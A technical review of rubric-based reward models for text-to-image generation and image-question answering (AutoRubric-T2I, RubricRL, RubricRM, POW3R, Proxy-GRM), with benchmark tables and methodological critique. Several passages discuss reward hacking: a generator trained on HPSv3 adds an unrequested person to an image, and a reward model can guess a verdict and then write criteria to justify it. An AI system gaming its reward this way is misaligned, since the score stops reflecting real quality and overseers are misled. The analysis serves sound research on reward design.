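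Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had already fitted weights in the same way in *VisionReward*, for 61 yes/no questions about images, using about 44,000 preference pairs. They wrote the questions by hand and fine-tuned the judge on nearly 98,000 questions about images that people had answered. AutoRubric-T2I instead has a VLM propose the criteria and does not fine-tune the judge.

### Finding criteria to weigh

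Kao and colleagues ran the procedure separately on HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic. They first select 256 preference pairs, using an existing reward model to estimate how clearly one image in each pair beats the other and clustering the prompts to keep the selection varied. They describe this as less than 0.01% of the usual preference data, but 256 pairs are about 0.02% of HPDv3's 1.17 million and 0.04% of Pick-a-Pic. Their figure also leaves out the validation pairs and any human choices used to train the existing reward model.

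Gemini 3 Flash then receives each pair with the human choice marked and explains that choice in terms of visual quality and match to the prompt. Further calls extract rules from the explanations and merge duplicates. The extraction prompt keeps its examples from a method for text, so the criteria for images begin "The assistant's responses should".

After that come ten rounds of the same steps:

1. The judge scores both images of every training pair on all the current criteria.
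2. The regression sets the weights, and the criteria with the 20 largest positive weights stay.
3. A validation set measures the accuracy of this rubric. The most accurate rubric of the ten rounds becomes the final one.
4. A sampler picks 16 training pairs for which the rubric prefers the wrong image.
5. Gemini sees each of these pairs together with the human choice and the current rubric, and explains which quality the rubric fails to cover. Another call turns the explanation into new criteria, which join the surviving ones in the next round.

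The sampler in step 4 divides the misranked pairs into three classes. Small-margin errors involve subtle differences that the rubric narrowly gets wrong. Large-margin errors suggest that the rubric is missing something important. In the third class, both images score highly, and the rubric needs finer criteria to separate them. A pair drops out once the sampler has picked it more than four times, because its label may be wrong.

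Kao and colleagues write that the early rounds concentrate on large-margin errors, but their settings draw 60% of the early sample from small-margin errors, 40% from large-margin errors, and none from high-scoring pairs. The published HPDv3 rubric for Qwen3-VL-8B comes from round 3, before high-scoring pairs could have contributed to it. The Pick-a-Pic rubric comes from round 6.

So in both cases the later rounds produced nothing that did better on the validation pairs. The reported number of judge calls implies there were only between 50 and 100 of these pairs, few enough that luck must affect which round wins.

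### A greedy search

Finding the weights for a fixed list of criteria is easy. The loss is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and the regression takes less than a second. Choosing the list is harder because any sentence could be a criterion, and Kao and colleagues frame the problem as choosing from infinitely many. In practice, they use a greedy search that improves the current list one step at a time, adding criteria based on the latest errors and removing those that don't help at that moment.

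A greedy search can discard a useful criterion because it overlaps with another. Suppose a criterion about hands gets a weight of zero in round 2 because a broader one about anatomy predicts the same choices. If the broader one drops out in round 5, the criterion about hands returns only if Gemini writes it again. Kao and colleagues cite a proof that a related method converges when it adds candidates at random. The proof doesn't cover this case, because Gemini's suggestions aren't random draws from all possible criteria and the limit of 20 can remove useful ones. The final rubric may not be the best one of its size, and a second run could produce quite a different list.

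### Accuracy on human choices

Kao and colleagues use Multimodal RewardBench 2 as the out-of-domain test because none of its pairs were used to learn the rubrics. They compare their method with two that they adapted from text, Xie and colleagues' Auto-Rubric and Tevin Wang and Chenyan Xiong's AutoRule. AutoRule extracts rules from explanations of preferences and weights them equally. The table shows the percentage of text-to-image pairs on which each judge agreed with people. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a rubric learned from HPDv3 and the second for one learned from Pick-a-Pic.

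| Judge | No rubric, both images at once | No rubric, one image at a time | AutoRule | Auto-Rubric | AutoRubric-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 58.0 | 59.1 / 56.4 | 57.5 / 57.0 | 62.5 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 56.9 | 65.0 / 63.5 | 63.4 / 58.8 | 65.4 / 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 62.1 | 67.6 / 64.7 | 63.8 / 58.6 | 70.8 / 71.4 |

HPSv3 scores 59.4% in the same comparison, and scored 60.2% when Hu and colleagues ran it. The small Qwen judge with a learned rubric therefore beats a model trained on thousands of times more preference pairs, but only by 2 or 3 points. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

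Kao and colleagues emphasise a far bigger improvement, from 26.5% to 62.5%, for Qwen3-VL-8B judging one image at a time. The 26.5% counts every tie as a failure. Without a rubric, the judge gave both images the same score in about 63% of pairs and was right in about 72% of the rest. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is the 58.0% in the table. The rubric score is a sum of twenty probabilities and almost never ties, so much of the apparent improvement comes from eliminating ties.

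The rubric helps less as the judge gets stronger. Showing Gemini both images with no rubric works about as well as giving it 20 learned criteria. But GRPO needs a score for each image, and the rubric adds about 9 points when Gemini judges images one at a time. Judging them separately also avoids position bias.

AutoRubric-T2I's elaborate search has no clear accuracy advantage over ARR. Tian and colleagues got Qwen3-VL-8B to 62.7% on the same benchmark with a rubric merged by a language model. Their method uses one judge call per pair, while AutoRubric-T2I needs about 40. Their result also suggests that Kao and colleagues' adaptation of Auto-Rubric, which scored 57.5%, is a rather weak version of that approach.

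Accuracy during training may well be lower than any of these figures, because GRPO compares only images from a single generator, and Hu and colleagues found such pairs harder. Qwen3-VL-32B without a rubric scored 59.1% on text-to-image pairs from one generator and 71.0% on pairs from two. Both outputs come from the same model in 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, counting text-to-image and other pairs together, but Kao and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds of pair separately.

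Scalar models still score higher than Qwen3-VL-8B with a rubric when the test pairs come from the dataset used to derive that rubric. With the HPDv3 rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 63.9% on HPDv3. Kao and colleagues measured 74.0% for HPSv3 on the same dataset, and Ma and colleagues reported 76.9%. With the Pick-a-Pic rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 63.2% on Pick-a-Pic, about 7 points below the 70.5% that Ma and colleagues report for PickScore, which matches the original Pick-a-Pic result. Kao and colleagues' table lists PickScore at 63.8%, but they appear to have swapped its row with HPSv2's.

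The HPDv3 rubric raises Gemini's accuracy on HPDv3 from 65.6%, with both images and no rubric, to 70.0%. The Pick-a-Pic rubric raises it only to 66.8%. So a rubric learned from the 256 pairs seems to reflect something about the particular people who labelled them.

### Which parts of the method help

Kao and colleagues started with AutoRule and added the parts of their method one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Each row below adds to the one above it, and the figures are accuracies on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

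| Version | Learned from HPDv3 | Learned from Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule, equal weights | 59.1 | 56.4 |
| L1 regression, negative weights allowed | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Positive weights only | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Several rounds, new criteria from random pairs | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| New criteria from misranked pairs | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Varied seed pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 |

The regression on its own does almost nothing until the negative weights go. After that, the better choice of pairs contributes at least as much as the statistics. Most single steps are smaller than the standard error, but the accuracy rises at every step in both columns, which is some reassurance. (The appendix gives a different figure for the last step, a drop from 62.4% to 60.3% without the varied seeds.)

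On HPDv3's own test set, which is far larger at 34,344 pairs, the complete method beats AutoRule by just 1.1 points when both learn from HPDv3. The experiments also don't separate the effect of choosing criteria from the effect of weighting them. That would require measuring accuracy again with the final 20 criteria weighted equally.

### Training with the rubric

The generator in the training experiments is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO samples 24 images per prompt, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores each of them on the whole rubric, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a VLM-based scalar reward. Kao and colleagues used the weighted sum as the reward and changed nothing else in Flow-GRPO. They report these scores:

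| Reward used in training | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, from HPDv3 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
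| AutoRule, from Pick-a-Pic | 68.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

AutoRubric-T2I outscores both the scalar reward and AutoRule in every column, leading AutoRule by 0.4 to 3.7 points. On UniGenBench++ with HPDv3, AutoRule's equally weighted criteria account for most of AutoRubric-T2I's improvement over HPSv3, with 3.3 of 3.9 points on short prompts and 3.7 of 4.3 on long ones.

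The comparison lacks a run in which Qwen3-VL-8B scores images without a rubric. In ARR's experiments, about four fifths of the gain remained when the judge had no rubric. Without such a run, we can't rule out a similar result here.

The generator scores lower on UniGenBench++ after training on HPSv3 than before. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, and the snowball picture illustrates one form it can take. The prompt called for a chef hat hidden behind a snowball, and the HPSv3-trained generator added an unrequested person. Kao and colleagues scored that picture on their rubric, where it did well on visual quality and badly on prompt details and structure. The generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I drew the hidden hat as the prompt specified.

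Kao and colleagues leave open how best to combine rubric scores with a scalar reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this combination.

In a human evaluation, thirty graduate students each chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the original generator, and the other three came from generators trained with a scalar reward, with AutoRule and with AutoRubric-T2I. The students picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The reported margin of error of about 4 points treats the 600 votes as independent, but they cover only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

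### What one rubric misses

A single rubric used for all prompts contains criteria that are irrelevant to most of them. The judge is therefore instructed to answer "Yes" when a criterion mentions something the prompt doesn't. Both images then get nearly the same score on that criterion, so it has little effect on the comparison.

Requirements that no criterion mentions are a bigger problem. No criterion in the published HPDv3 rubric for Qwen3-VL-8B covers one object hiding another, so for the snowball prompt the judge has to assess that requirement under a general criterion, such as whether the image includes everything in the prompt. A prompt with twelve unusual requirements gets the same few general criteria as a prompt with one, and a single "Yes" probability has to cover all twelve.

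Some criteria in this rubric excuse mistakes. One, with a weight of 0.76, has the judge "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy", such as object counts and lettering, when an image looks much better overall. This criterion and two similar ones have a total weight of 2.24, compared with 1.40 for the four that plainly require the requested objects and details. In the bakery example, the first criterion would help the image with four loaves. It is also hard to apply, because the judge sees only one image and can't tell whether it looks better than the other. ARR's instructions rule out comparative wording for this reason.

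The excuses may accurately describe how the HPDv3 labellers chose, since people sometimes prefer a beautiful image with a mistake in it. But they are odd to reward in a generator that is supposed to follow its prompt. The Pick-a-Pic rubric is stricter, but its criterion for following every instruction, including numbers and positions, ranks only 19th of 22.

Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may not suit unusual prompts, such as prompts for highly stylised images or images with a lot of lettering. They propose keeping the criteria and refitting the weights on a small sample of the new kind. *RubricRM* (2026) argues more broadly that fixed criteria cannot adapt to different instructions, and it creates new ones for each input, as *RubricRL* (2025) does for each prompt. *WeLM-Image* (2026) combines the two approaches in its alignment reward, which selects the relevant criteria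 for each prompt from a fixed pool, then fills in the details and weights them.

### What a weight shows

The size of a criterion's weight depends on several things besides how much people care about it. In the HPDv3 rubric for Qwen3-VL-8B, lighting and colour have the highest weight, 1.52, and a criterion for including all the main subjects has a weight of 0.10. These weights alone don't show that people care more about lighting and colour than about including the main subjects.

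A criterion's influence also depends on how often it applies. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the top criterion learned from Pick-a-Pic (weight 1.84) requires accurate materials on well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean", and the second (1.70) concerns refraction in glass sculptures. These seem unlikely to be what Pick-a-Pic's users cared about most. For nearly all prompts, the two images should score about the same on such a criterion, so a few training pairs can determine its weight. A fairer measure of influence would multiply each weight by the typical difference in scores, which Kao and colleagues don't report.

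The weights also depend on the judge. When Qwen3-VL-32B replaces the 8-billion-parameter version on HPDv3, detailed textures get the largest weight, 2.03, followed by the right emotional expression at 1.39. The labellers' preferences were the same in both runs, so the change comes partly from differences in what the judges can detect, and perhaps partly from chance in the search.

Correlated criteria also make the weights hard to interpret, as is common in regression. HPDv3 mixes real photographs with images from 16 generators, some much older than others. Newer generators tend to be better at light, anatomy and detail together, so a person who chose an image for its hands will often have chosen the better-lit one too. A regression on such choices can give lighting a large weight even if few people were thinking about it. Researchers could test whether lighting affects people's choices by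 changing only the lighting in an image and asking which version they prefer, but Kao and colleagues have not done this.

A criterion that only correlates with people's reasons for choosing an image predicts more choices from the same data almost as well as the reasons themselves. The difference matters a great deal in training, because the generator can increase its reward by giving every scene cinematic light without getting any better at hands.

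## RubricRL and RubricRM: new criteria for each prompt

RubricRL and RubricRM avoid the limits of a single general rubric by writing new criteria for each prompt. RubricRL, from November 2025, turns the prompt into a checklist of ten yes/no criteria and rewards an image generator according to the share of them that its image meets. RubricRM, from August 2026, is a trained reward model that takes two images for the same prompt, writes a short weighted rubric and scores both images on it.

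### Ten yes/no criteria

In *RubricRL*, Xuelu Feng, Yunsheng Li and colleagues use OpenAI's o4-mini both to write the rubrics and to judge with them. When writing a rubric, the model sees the prompt but no images. Its instructions list eight aspects that might matter, including lettering, object counts, attributes and positions, and it can skip any that don't apply. The order of such a list can influence a model's answer, so Feng and colleagues shuffle it and ask several times for ten criteria. Then o4-mini picks the ten most important from the pool.

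The instructions for this last step reserve six or seven places for "GenEval-priority" criteria, such as object identity, colour, position and count. The rest go to "DPG-priority" criteria for visual quality. Feng and colleagues test the trained generators on the same two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. Some of the gain on GenEval may therefore come from aiming the reward at the skills it measures, although the training prompts come from other sources and the criteria are sensible things to check in any picture.

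The judge receives one image and one criterion per call and answers 1 or 0. The reward is the plain average:

R = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀) / 10

For the bakery prompt, o4-mini might settle on the ten criteria below, applied here to the same two images as before.

| Criterion | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| There are loaves of bread | 1 | 1 |
| There are exactly three loaves | 0 | 1 |
| The loaves are round | 1 | 1 |
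| The loaves are on a shelf | 1 | 1 |
| The shelf is blue | 1 | 1 |
| The sign reads OPEN | 1 | 0 |
| The scene is a bakery window | 1 | 1 |
| The light looks like dusk | 1 | 0 |
| The objects look physically realistic | 1 | 1 |
| The background fits the scene | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **0.9** | **0.8** |

During training, the generator makes 16 images for the prompt. Feng and colleagues keep four for the GRPO update, choosing some for their high rewards and the others at random.

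*RubricRL* weights all ten criteria equally in its formula, although its abstract describes a "prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism". The weighting adapts only in that an aspect with more criteria counts for more. In the bakery example, an image without any loaves fails the first four criteria and loses 0.4, while an image with a misspelt sign loses 0.1, even though nobody decided that the loaves were four times as important as the sign.

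### Importance and usefulness for training

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026) argues that a weight based on a criterion's importance is a poor guide to what a model can learn at a given moment. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues sampled groups of answers from two VLMs on 1,300 prompts, some about images and some about health. For 17–26% of the criteria, every answer in the group met the criterion, and for another 20–33%, none did. GRPO can learn nothing from either kind, yet together they carried 45–51% of the weight. The human-assigned weights had essentially no correlation with how much the answers differed on each criterion.

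That figure overstates the problem. The weight on such criteria cancels out, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the size of the update. The update then depends on the relative weights of the criteria that do separate the outputs.

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, which is larger if the outputs differed more on that criterion in the previous pass through the data. It then rescales the weights so that each category of criteria, such as visual perception or truthfulness, keeps its share of the reward. Suppose three criteria in one category have equal weights, and that all 16 images have a blue shelf, 15 have the right sign and 8 have three loaves. After each pass, the factors would move a fifth of the way towards 0.67 for the shelf, 0.98 for the sign and 1.50 for the loaves.

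Training with fixed weights raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average rubric score on new image questions from 42.6% to 47.1%, while training with POW3R raised it to 48.8%. About half of POW3R's advantage came from giving the categories equal shares, without adaptive factors. POW3R also reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps than fixed weights. These results are for written answers, and Tyagi and colleagues did not train an image generator.

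The idea still seems relevant to RubricRL. An average of ten yes/no answers can take only eleven values, so images with different faults often tie. An image with four loaves and one with a misspelt sign both get 0.9 if they are otherwise fine, so GRPO treats them as equally good. Unequal weights, based on either importance or current usefulness, would separate them.

### What RubricRL adds to a generator

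The first version of *RubricRL* covers two autoregressive generators, which produce an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model produces words. One is built on Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) and the other on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion). A revised version adds two diffusion generators. Keeping everything else the same, Feng and colleagues also trained each generator with six other rewards: CLIPScore (CLIP's similarity between image and prompt), HPSv2, two other learned scores and two fixed mixtures of several rewards. The table compares RubricRL with the best of the six.

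| Generator | GenEval: before | Best other reward | RubricRL | DPG-Bench: before | Best other reward | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-based | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-based | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

RubricRL scores highest in all eight comparisons, by a clear margin on GenEval and a smaller one on DPG-Bench, but some of the numbers are odd. The paper reports a DPG-Bench score of 64.0 for FLUX.1-dev before training, while Tian and colleagues measured 83.8 for the same generator. For the Qwen2.5-based generator, the results after training with one of the learned scores match those from before training to four decimal places in every GenEval category, so either that training run changed nothing or someone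 copied the wrong row.

The ablations, all on the Phi3-based generator and GenEval, suggest that the judge matters as much as the checklist. When open Qwen2.5-VL judges replaced o4-mini, the score fell to 0.791 with the 3-billion-parameter judge, 0.796 with the 7-billion and 0.812 with the 32-billion. Even the largest barely beat CLIPScore (0.809), which needs far less compute. The checklist's own contribution is unknown because no run had o4-mini give each image one overall score without a rubric. In ARR's experiments, a run of that kind achieved most of the gain.

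The number of criteria made a large difference to the score, which rose from 0.787 with four criteria to 0.833 with eight and 0.847 with ten, then fell slightly to 0.843 with twelve. Yes/no answers worked better than graded ones, which scored 0.817. Generating 16 images and keeping four added only about 0.012 compared with generating four.

A judge's mistakes can keep a generator from learning to count. On GenEval's counting prompts, the Phi3-based generator improved from 0.456 to 0.613, but the weaker Qwen2.5-based one slipped from 0.250 to 0.247. Feng and colleagues found that the judge, o4-mini, often miscounts when objects overlap or merge. Objects do this in a weak generator's images, so generators that are bad at counting get the least reliable rewards for it.

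Checking 16 images against ten criteria takes 160 judgements per prompt. One pass through the training data cost about $1,180 in o4-mini calls and took 35 hours, compared with 17 hours for CLIPScore.

### How RubricRM learned to write rubrics

RubricRM does the whole job in one pass. It analyses the prompt, chooses three to five dimensions with weights that add up to 100%, and gives each image 0 to 4 points on every dimension. The image with the higher weighted total wins. *RubricRM*, by Zijian Kan, Wei Wang and colleagues, includes an example with a flooded cranberry bog, red berries and geese flying in a V:

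| Dimension | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Visual realism and detail | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Composition and aesthetics | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Logical consistency | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **4.00** | **1.10** |

This rubric's four dimensions would suit almost any picture, and the geese and berries appear only in the notes under them. The instructions call for each dimension to cover a single aspect, but "prompt adherence" covers the bog, the berries and the geese together. RubricRM is also supposed to write its own scoring rules, but in this example the fixed instructions define each score from 0 to 4.

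To create training examples, Kan, Wang and colleagues started from pairs that people had already labelled. The text-to-image pairs came from HPDv3 and two other public collections. The team added new pairs for kinds of prompt that these collections rarely include, keeping a pair only if all three experts preferred the same image and the ratings differed by more than 5 points out of 10. The editing pairs came from the public collection EditReward-Data.

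Gemini 3.1 Pro then received the prompt, both images and the human choice, and wrote a rubric with scores that explained the choice. The researchers discarded answers that were badly formed or gave the wrong image the higher weighted total. This left 31,835 examples for generation and 30,695 for editing.

A teacher model that is shown the human choice can easily produce criteria to justify it. Kan, Wang and colleagues had three teachers, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, write rubrics for the same 400 labelled comparisons. On average, any two teachers' rubrics shared only about half of their dimensions. The same human choice can evidently be explained in many different ways, and RubricRM learned the Gemini teacher's explanations.

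Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 or 9 billion parameters learns to reproduce Gemini's rubric and scores without seeing the human label. In reinforcement learning, the model receives Gemini's rubric ready-made and writes only the assessments and scores. For each dimension i with weight wᵢ, the reward compares the gap between the two images' scores with the gap in Gemini's:

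R = Σ wᵢ × (1 − |model's gap − Gemini's gap| / 8) × φᵢ

Here φᵢ is 1 if both gaps favour the same image or both are zero, 0.6 if only one of them is zero, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. One of the paper's examples has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot":

| Dimension | Weight | Gemini's scores (A / B) | Model's scores (A / B) | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
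| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0.875 |
| Thematic depiction | 0.3 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 0.0625 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0.875 |

The total is 0.63, although the model correctly chose image B overall. A reward based only on the final choice would not have penalized the mistake on the second dimension.

This stage rewards only agreement with Gemini's scores. The human label affects the reward indirectly, through the filter on Gemini's answers. The reward also doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so 4 and 2 earn the same as 2 and 0. The model gets no reward for writing a good rubric. Proxy-GRM, a reward model for VLM answers, adds one.

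### What the rubrics add to the labels

Kan, Wang and colleagues also trained models on the human labels alone, to compare with the rubric examples. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter models. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs of generated images, and GenAI-Bench-Verified keeps only the pairs for which three new experts all agreed with the original label. The paper renames the two editing benchmarks in the last rows because both are called EditReward-Bench elsewhere.

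| Test | Untrained | Labels only | Rubric examples | Rubric examples, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | 66.9 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| GenAI-Bench | 63.4 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| GenAI-Bench-Verified | 72.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 64.4 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| EditReward-ERB | 37.4 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
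| EditScore-ERB | 72.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 |

On GenAI-Bench, the labels alone produce about four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning, but on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 they produce none of it. Reinforcement learning then adds between 0.5 and 1.7 points. The rubrics seem to help, with one exception among the smaller models, where labels alone did 2.1 points better on EditScore-ERB.

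It is less clear that the rubric format is the reason. Each example also contains Gemini's comments on each image's faults, so a small model may be learning to detect the faults that Gemini detects. Fine-tuning on free-form critiques by Gemini would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include that experiment.

The full results for text-to-image generation are 72.00, 74.12 and 84.45:

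| Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 9B | 65.5 | 72.8 | 81.7 |
| Best earlier reward model, 8B | 69.2 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| RubricRM, 9B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |

RubricRM performs nearly as well as its teacher model, even though it can run on a single graphics card. It beats the best earlier reward model by 2.8 points on the first benchmark, but its leads on the other two are too small to mean much.

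The editing version does better still. It scores 75.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 74.9% for Gemini and 67.2% for EditReward, a scalar model trained on the same source of editing pairs. On EditScore-ERB it scores 85.6% to Gemini's 81.6%. Tian and colleagues report only 61.2% for Gemini on what appears to be the same benchmark, so the size of that lead depends on how the test is run.

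### Writing criteria before or after seeing the images

RubricRL's checklists, like older ones, can miss qualities that the prompt doesn't mention. Annotators who checked 1,000 criteria found that 98.1% followed from the prompt and fewer than 1% added something unsupported, but they did not look for important criteria that were missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) treats such gaps as separate from a judge's mistakes, since a perfect judge would not remove them. The three or four criteria reserved for visual quality offer some protection. A separate aesthetic score for the Phi3-based generator rose from 4.96 to 5.36 during training, slightly more than with HPSv2 as the reward.

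RubricRM sees both images before writing its rubric, so it can include a fault that nobody would have predicted, such as the strange horizontal stripes in one of the cranberry bogs. It can also pick the winner first and then choose dimensions on which that image is better, which is how its training examples were made.

Kan, Wang and colleagues tested how stable the rubrics are, but did not isolate the effect of the images. Five rubrics for the same prompt and images had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for different prompts of the same type and 0.56 for prompts of different types. Part of the drop from 0.76 could come from changing the images rather than the prompt. Using the same prompt with a different pair of images would show how much the images influence the criteria.

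A third design lets the user choose the criteria. In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had people write up to five criteria for each pair of images and say which image was better on each criterion. The reward model learns to suggest criteria and to compare images on whichever ones it receives. A designer can ask about legibility and an illustrator about mood, and the two may get different winners for the same pair. The preferred image changes with the criterion in 35.4% of their benchmark, though Qian and colleagues picked such cases on purpose.

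DyCoRM chose correctly on 69.7% of single-criterion comparisons, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for HPSv3. The baseline figures need checking because 15 of the 16 baselines score exactly 1.3 points higher when the first image is the right answer than when the second is, and separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely.

### New criteria or one list for all prompts

Writing new criteria for each prompt doesn't necessarily take more compute. RubricRL needs 20 judgements to compare two images, about half as many as AutoRubric-T2I, plus a few calls to write a rubric that it can reuse throughout training. RubricRM needs one call, like ARR, but its answer is much longer than ARR's.

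RubricRM is harder than RubricRL to use for training a generator, and the paper reports no such training. Comparing every pair among 16 images takes 120 calls. Each pair also gets its own dimensions and weights, so an image that totals 3.1 in one comparison isn't necessarily better than one that totals 2.8 in another. RubricRL applies the same ten criteria to every image for a prompt, so its scores for those images are comparable.

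The evidence that new criteria improve accuracy is weaker than the results tables suggest. On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, RubricRM improved its 9-billion-parameter base model by 5.1 points using 31,835 examples. ARR improved Qwen3-VL-8B by the same amount with a single rubric drawn from 100 pairs and no training, although RubricRM started from a stronger model, which makes gains harder. On editing pairs, RubricRM gained 11.0 points and ARR 6.3, perhaps because what an edit should preserve varies so much between instructions.

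The closest comparison between fixed criteria and new criteria for each prompt is between UnifiedReward-Think and RubricRM, which use the same 9-billion-parameter base model but were trained on different data. UnifiedReward-Think, which uses fixed criteria in its reasoning, scores 6.5 points lower than RubricRM on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but only 1.3 points lower on GenAI-Bench. None of these papers keeps the judge and the training data the same and changes only whether the criteria are new for each prompt. Feng and colleagues could have done this with little extra work by giving o4-mini one fixed list of ten criteria for every prompt and training the same generator again.

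## Proxy-GRM: rewarding criteria that a second model can use

RubricRM's training gives no reward for writing a good rubric. If training rewards only the verdict, a model can guess which output people preferred and then write criteria that suit the guess. The result looks like an explanation, but another judge who relied on it could easily go wrong. To prevent this, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, add a proxy, a separate model that receives the rubric and has to find the preferred output with it. Their reward model, Proxy-GRM, earns part of its reward when the proxy gets the answer right. (GRM stands for generative reward model.)

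Proxy-GRM judges written answers about images, not generated images. Its input is an image, a question about it and two answers from VLMs. Suppose the image shows a teapot and two cups, and the question is what is on the table. One answer lists the teapot and cups. The other adds a plate of biscuits that isn't there. Proxy-GRM writes a rubric with weighted criteria, assesses both answers on each criterion, and gives its verdict as 1 or 2.

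### How the proxy enters the training

Qiu and colleagues start with about 60,000 preference pairs from four public collections, after removing duplicates and pairs in which the better answer was too obvious. Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger VLM, serves as the teacher and writes a rubric, an assessment and a verdict for each pair. About 25,000 pairs on which the teacher's verdict matched the label go into three sets:

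- 5,000 teach the proxy to follow a rubric.
- 10,000 train an alternative version of the proxy by reinforcement learning.
- 10,000 teach Proxy-GRM the format and give it a reasonable start.

Proxy-GRM's own reinforcement learning uses the other 35,000 pairs, which Qiu and colleagues call hard. These include the teacher's mistakes but presumably other pairs too, since a teacher that was right on only 25,000 of 60,000 pairs would be less accurate than random guessing.

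Proxy-GRM and the proxy both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The proxy learns from the teacher's examples to assess both answers against a given rubric and choose one. It never writes a rubric, and its weights stay frozen while Proxy-GRM trains.

For each hard pair, Proxy-GRM produces seven outputs. The proxy receives the picture, the question, both answers and the rubric from one output at a time, without Proxy-GRM's assessment or verdict. The reward for an output is

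R = verdict + proxy + 0.5 × format

The verdict term is +1 if Proxy-GRM chose the preferred answer and −1 if it didn't. The proxy term is +1 or −1 in the same way, depending on the proxy's choice. The format term is 1 for a correctly laid-out output and 0 otherwise. Here is a group of four correctly formatted outputs, with the adjusted rewards that GRPO would compute from them:

| Output | Proxy-GRM's verdict | Proxy's choice | Reward | Adjusted reward |
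|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 2.5 | +1.41 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | −1.5 | −1.41 |

The proxy term makes training favour only the output whose rubric also worked for the proxy. Without this term, outputs 1 and 2 would both earn 1.5, and GRPO would reinforce them equally.

Proxy-GRM gives a right verdict with a useless rubric the same reward as a wrong verdict with a useful one, which is a drawback in a model meant to give verdicts. The proxy term also doesn't act only on the rubric, because GRPO applies an output's adjusted reward to every word in it.

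Also, the proxy term can help Proxy-GRM learn about rubrics only on pairs where the proxy's choice depends on the rubric. The proxy receives the picture and both answers, although the abstract describes it as "using only the rubric as evidence". If it can detect without the rubric that there are no biscuits, it will choose correctly whatever the rubric contains. All seven outputs then get the same +1, which cancels out in GRPO.

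The usual way to grade rubrics is to prompt an outside model. Qiu and colleagues use a proxy instead, which costs little per call. This matters because one pass through the hard pairs takes 245,000 calls. They write that an outside model's grade can't serve as a reinforcement learning reward because it isn't differentiable, but this doesn't separate the two methods. The proxy's choice isn't differentiable either, and GRPO needs only a number for each output. RubricRL, for example, uses o4-mini's grades as rewards.

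After training, Proxy-GRM can run without the proxy. A developer can also keep the proxy and treat disagreement between the two models as a sign that Proxy-GRM may be wrong, although Qiu and colleagues don't report whether Proxy-GRM is less accurate when the models disagree.

### Accuracy with and without the proxy

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which Proxy-GRM chose the preferred answer after each kind of training.

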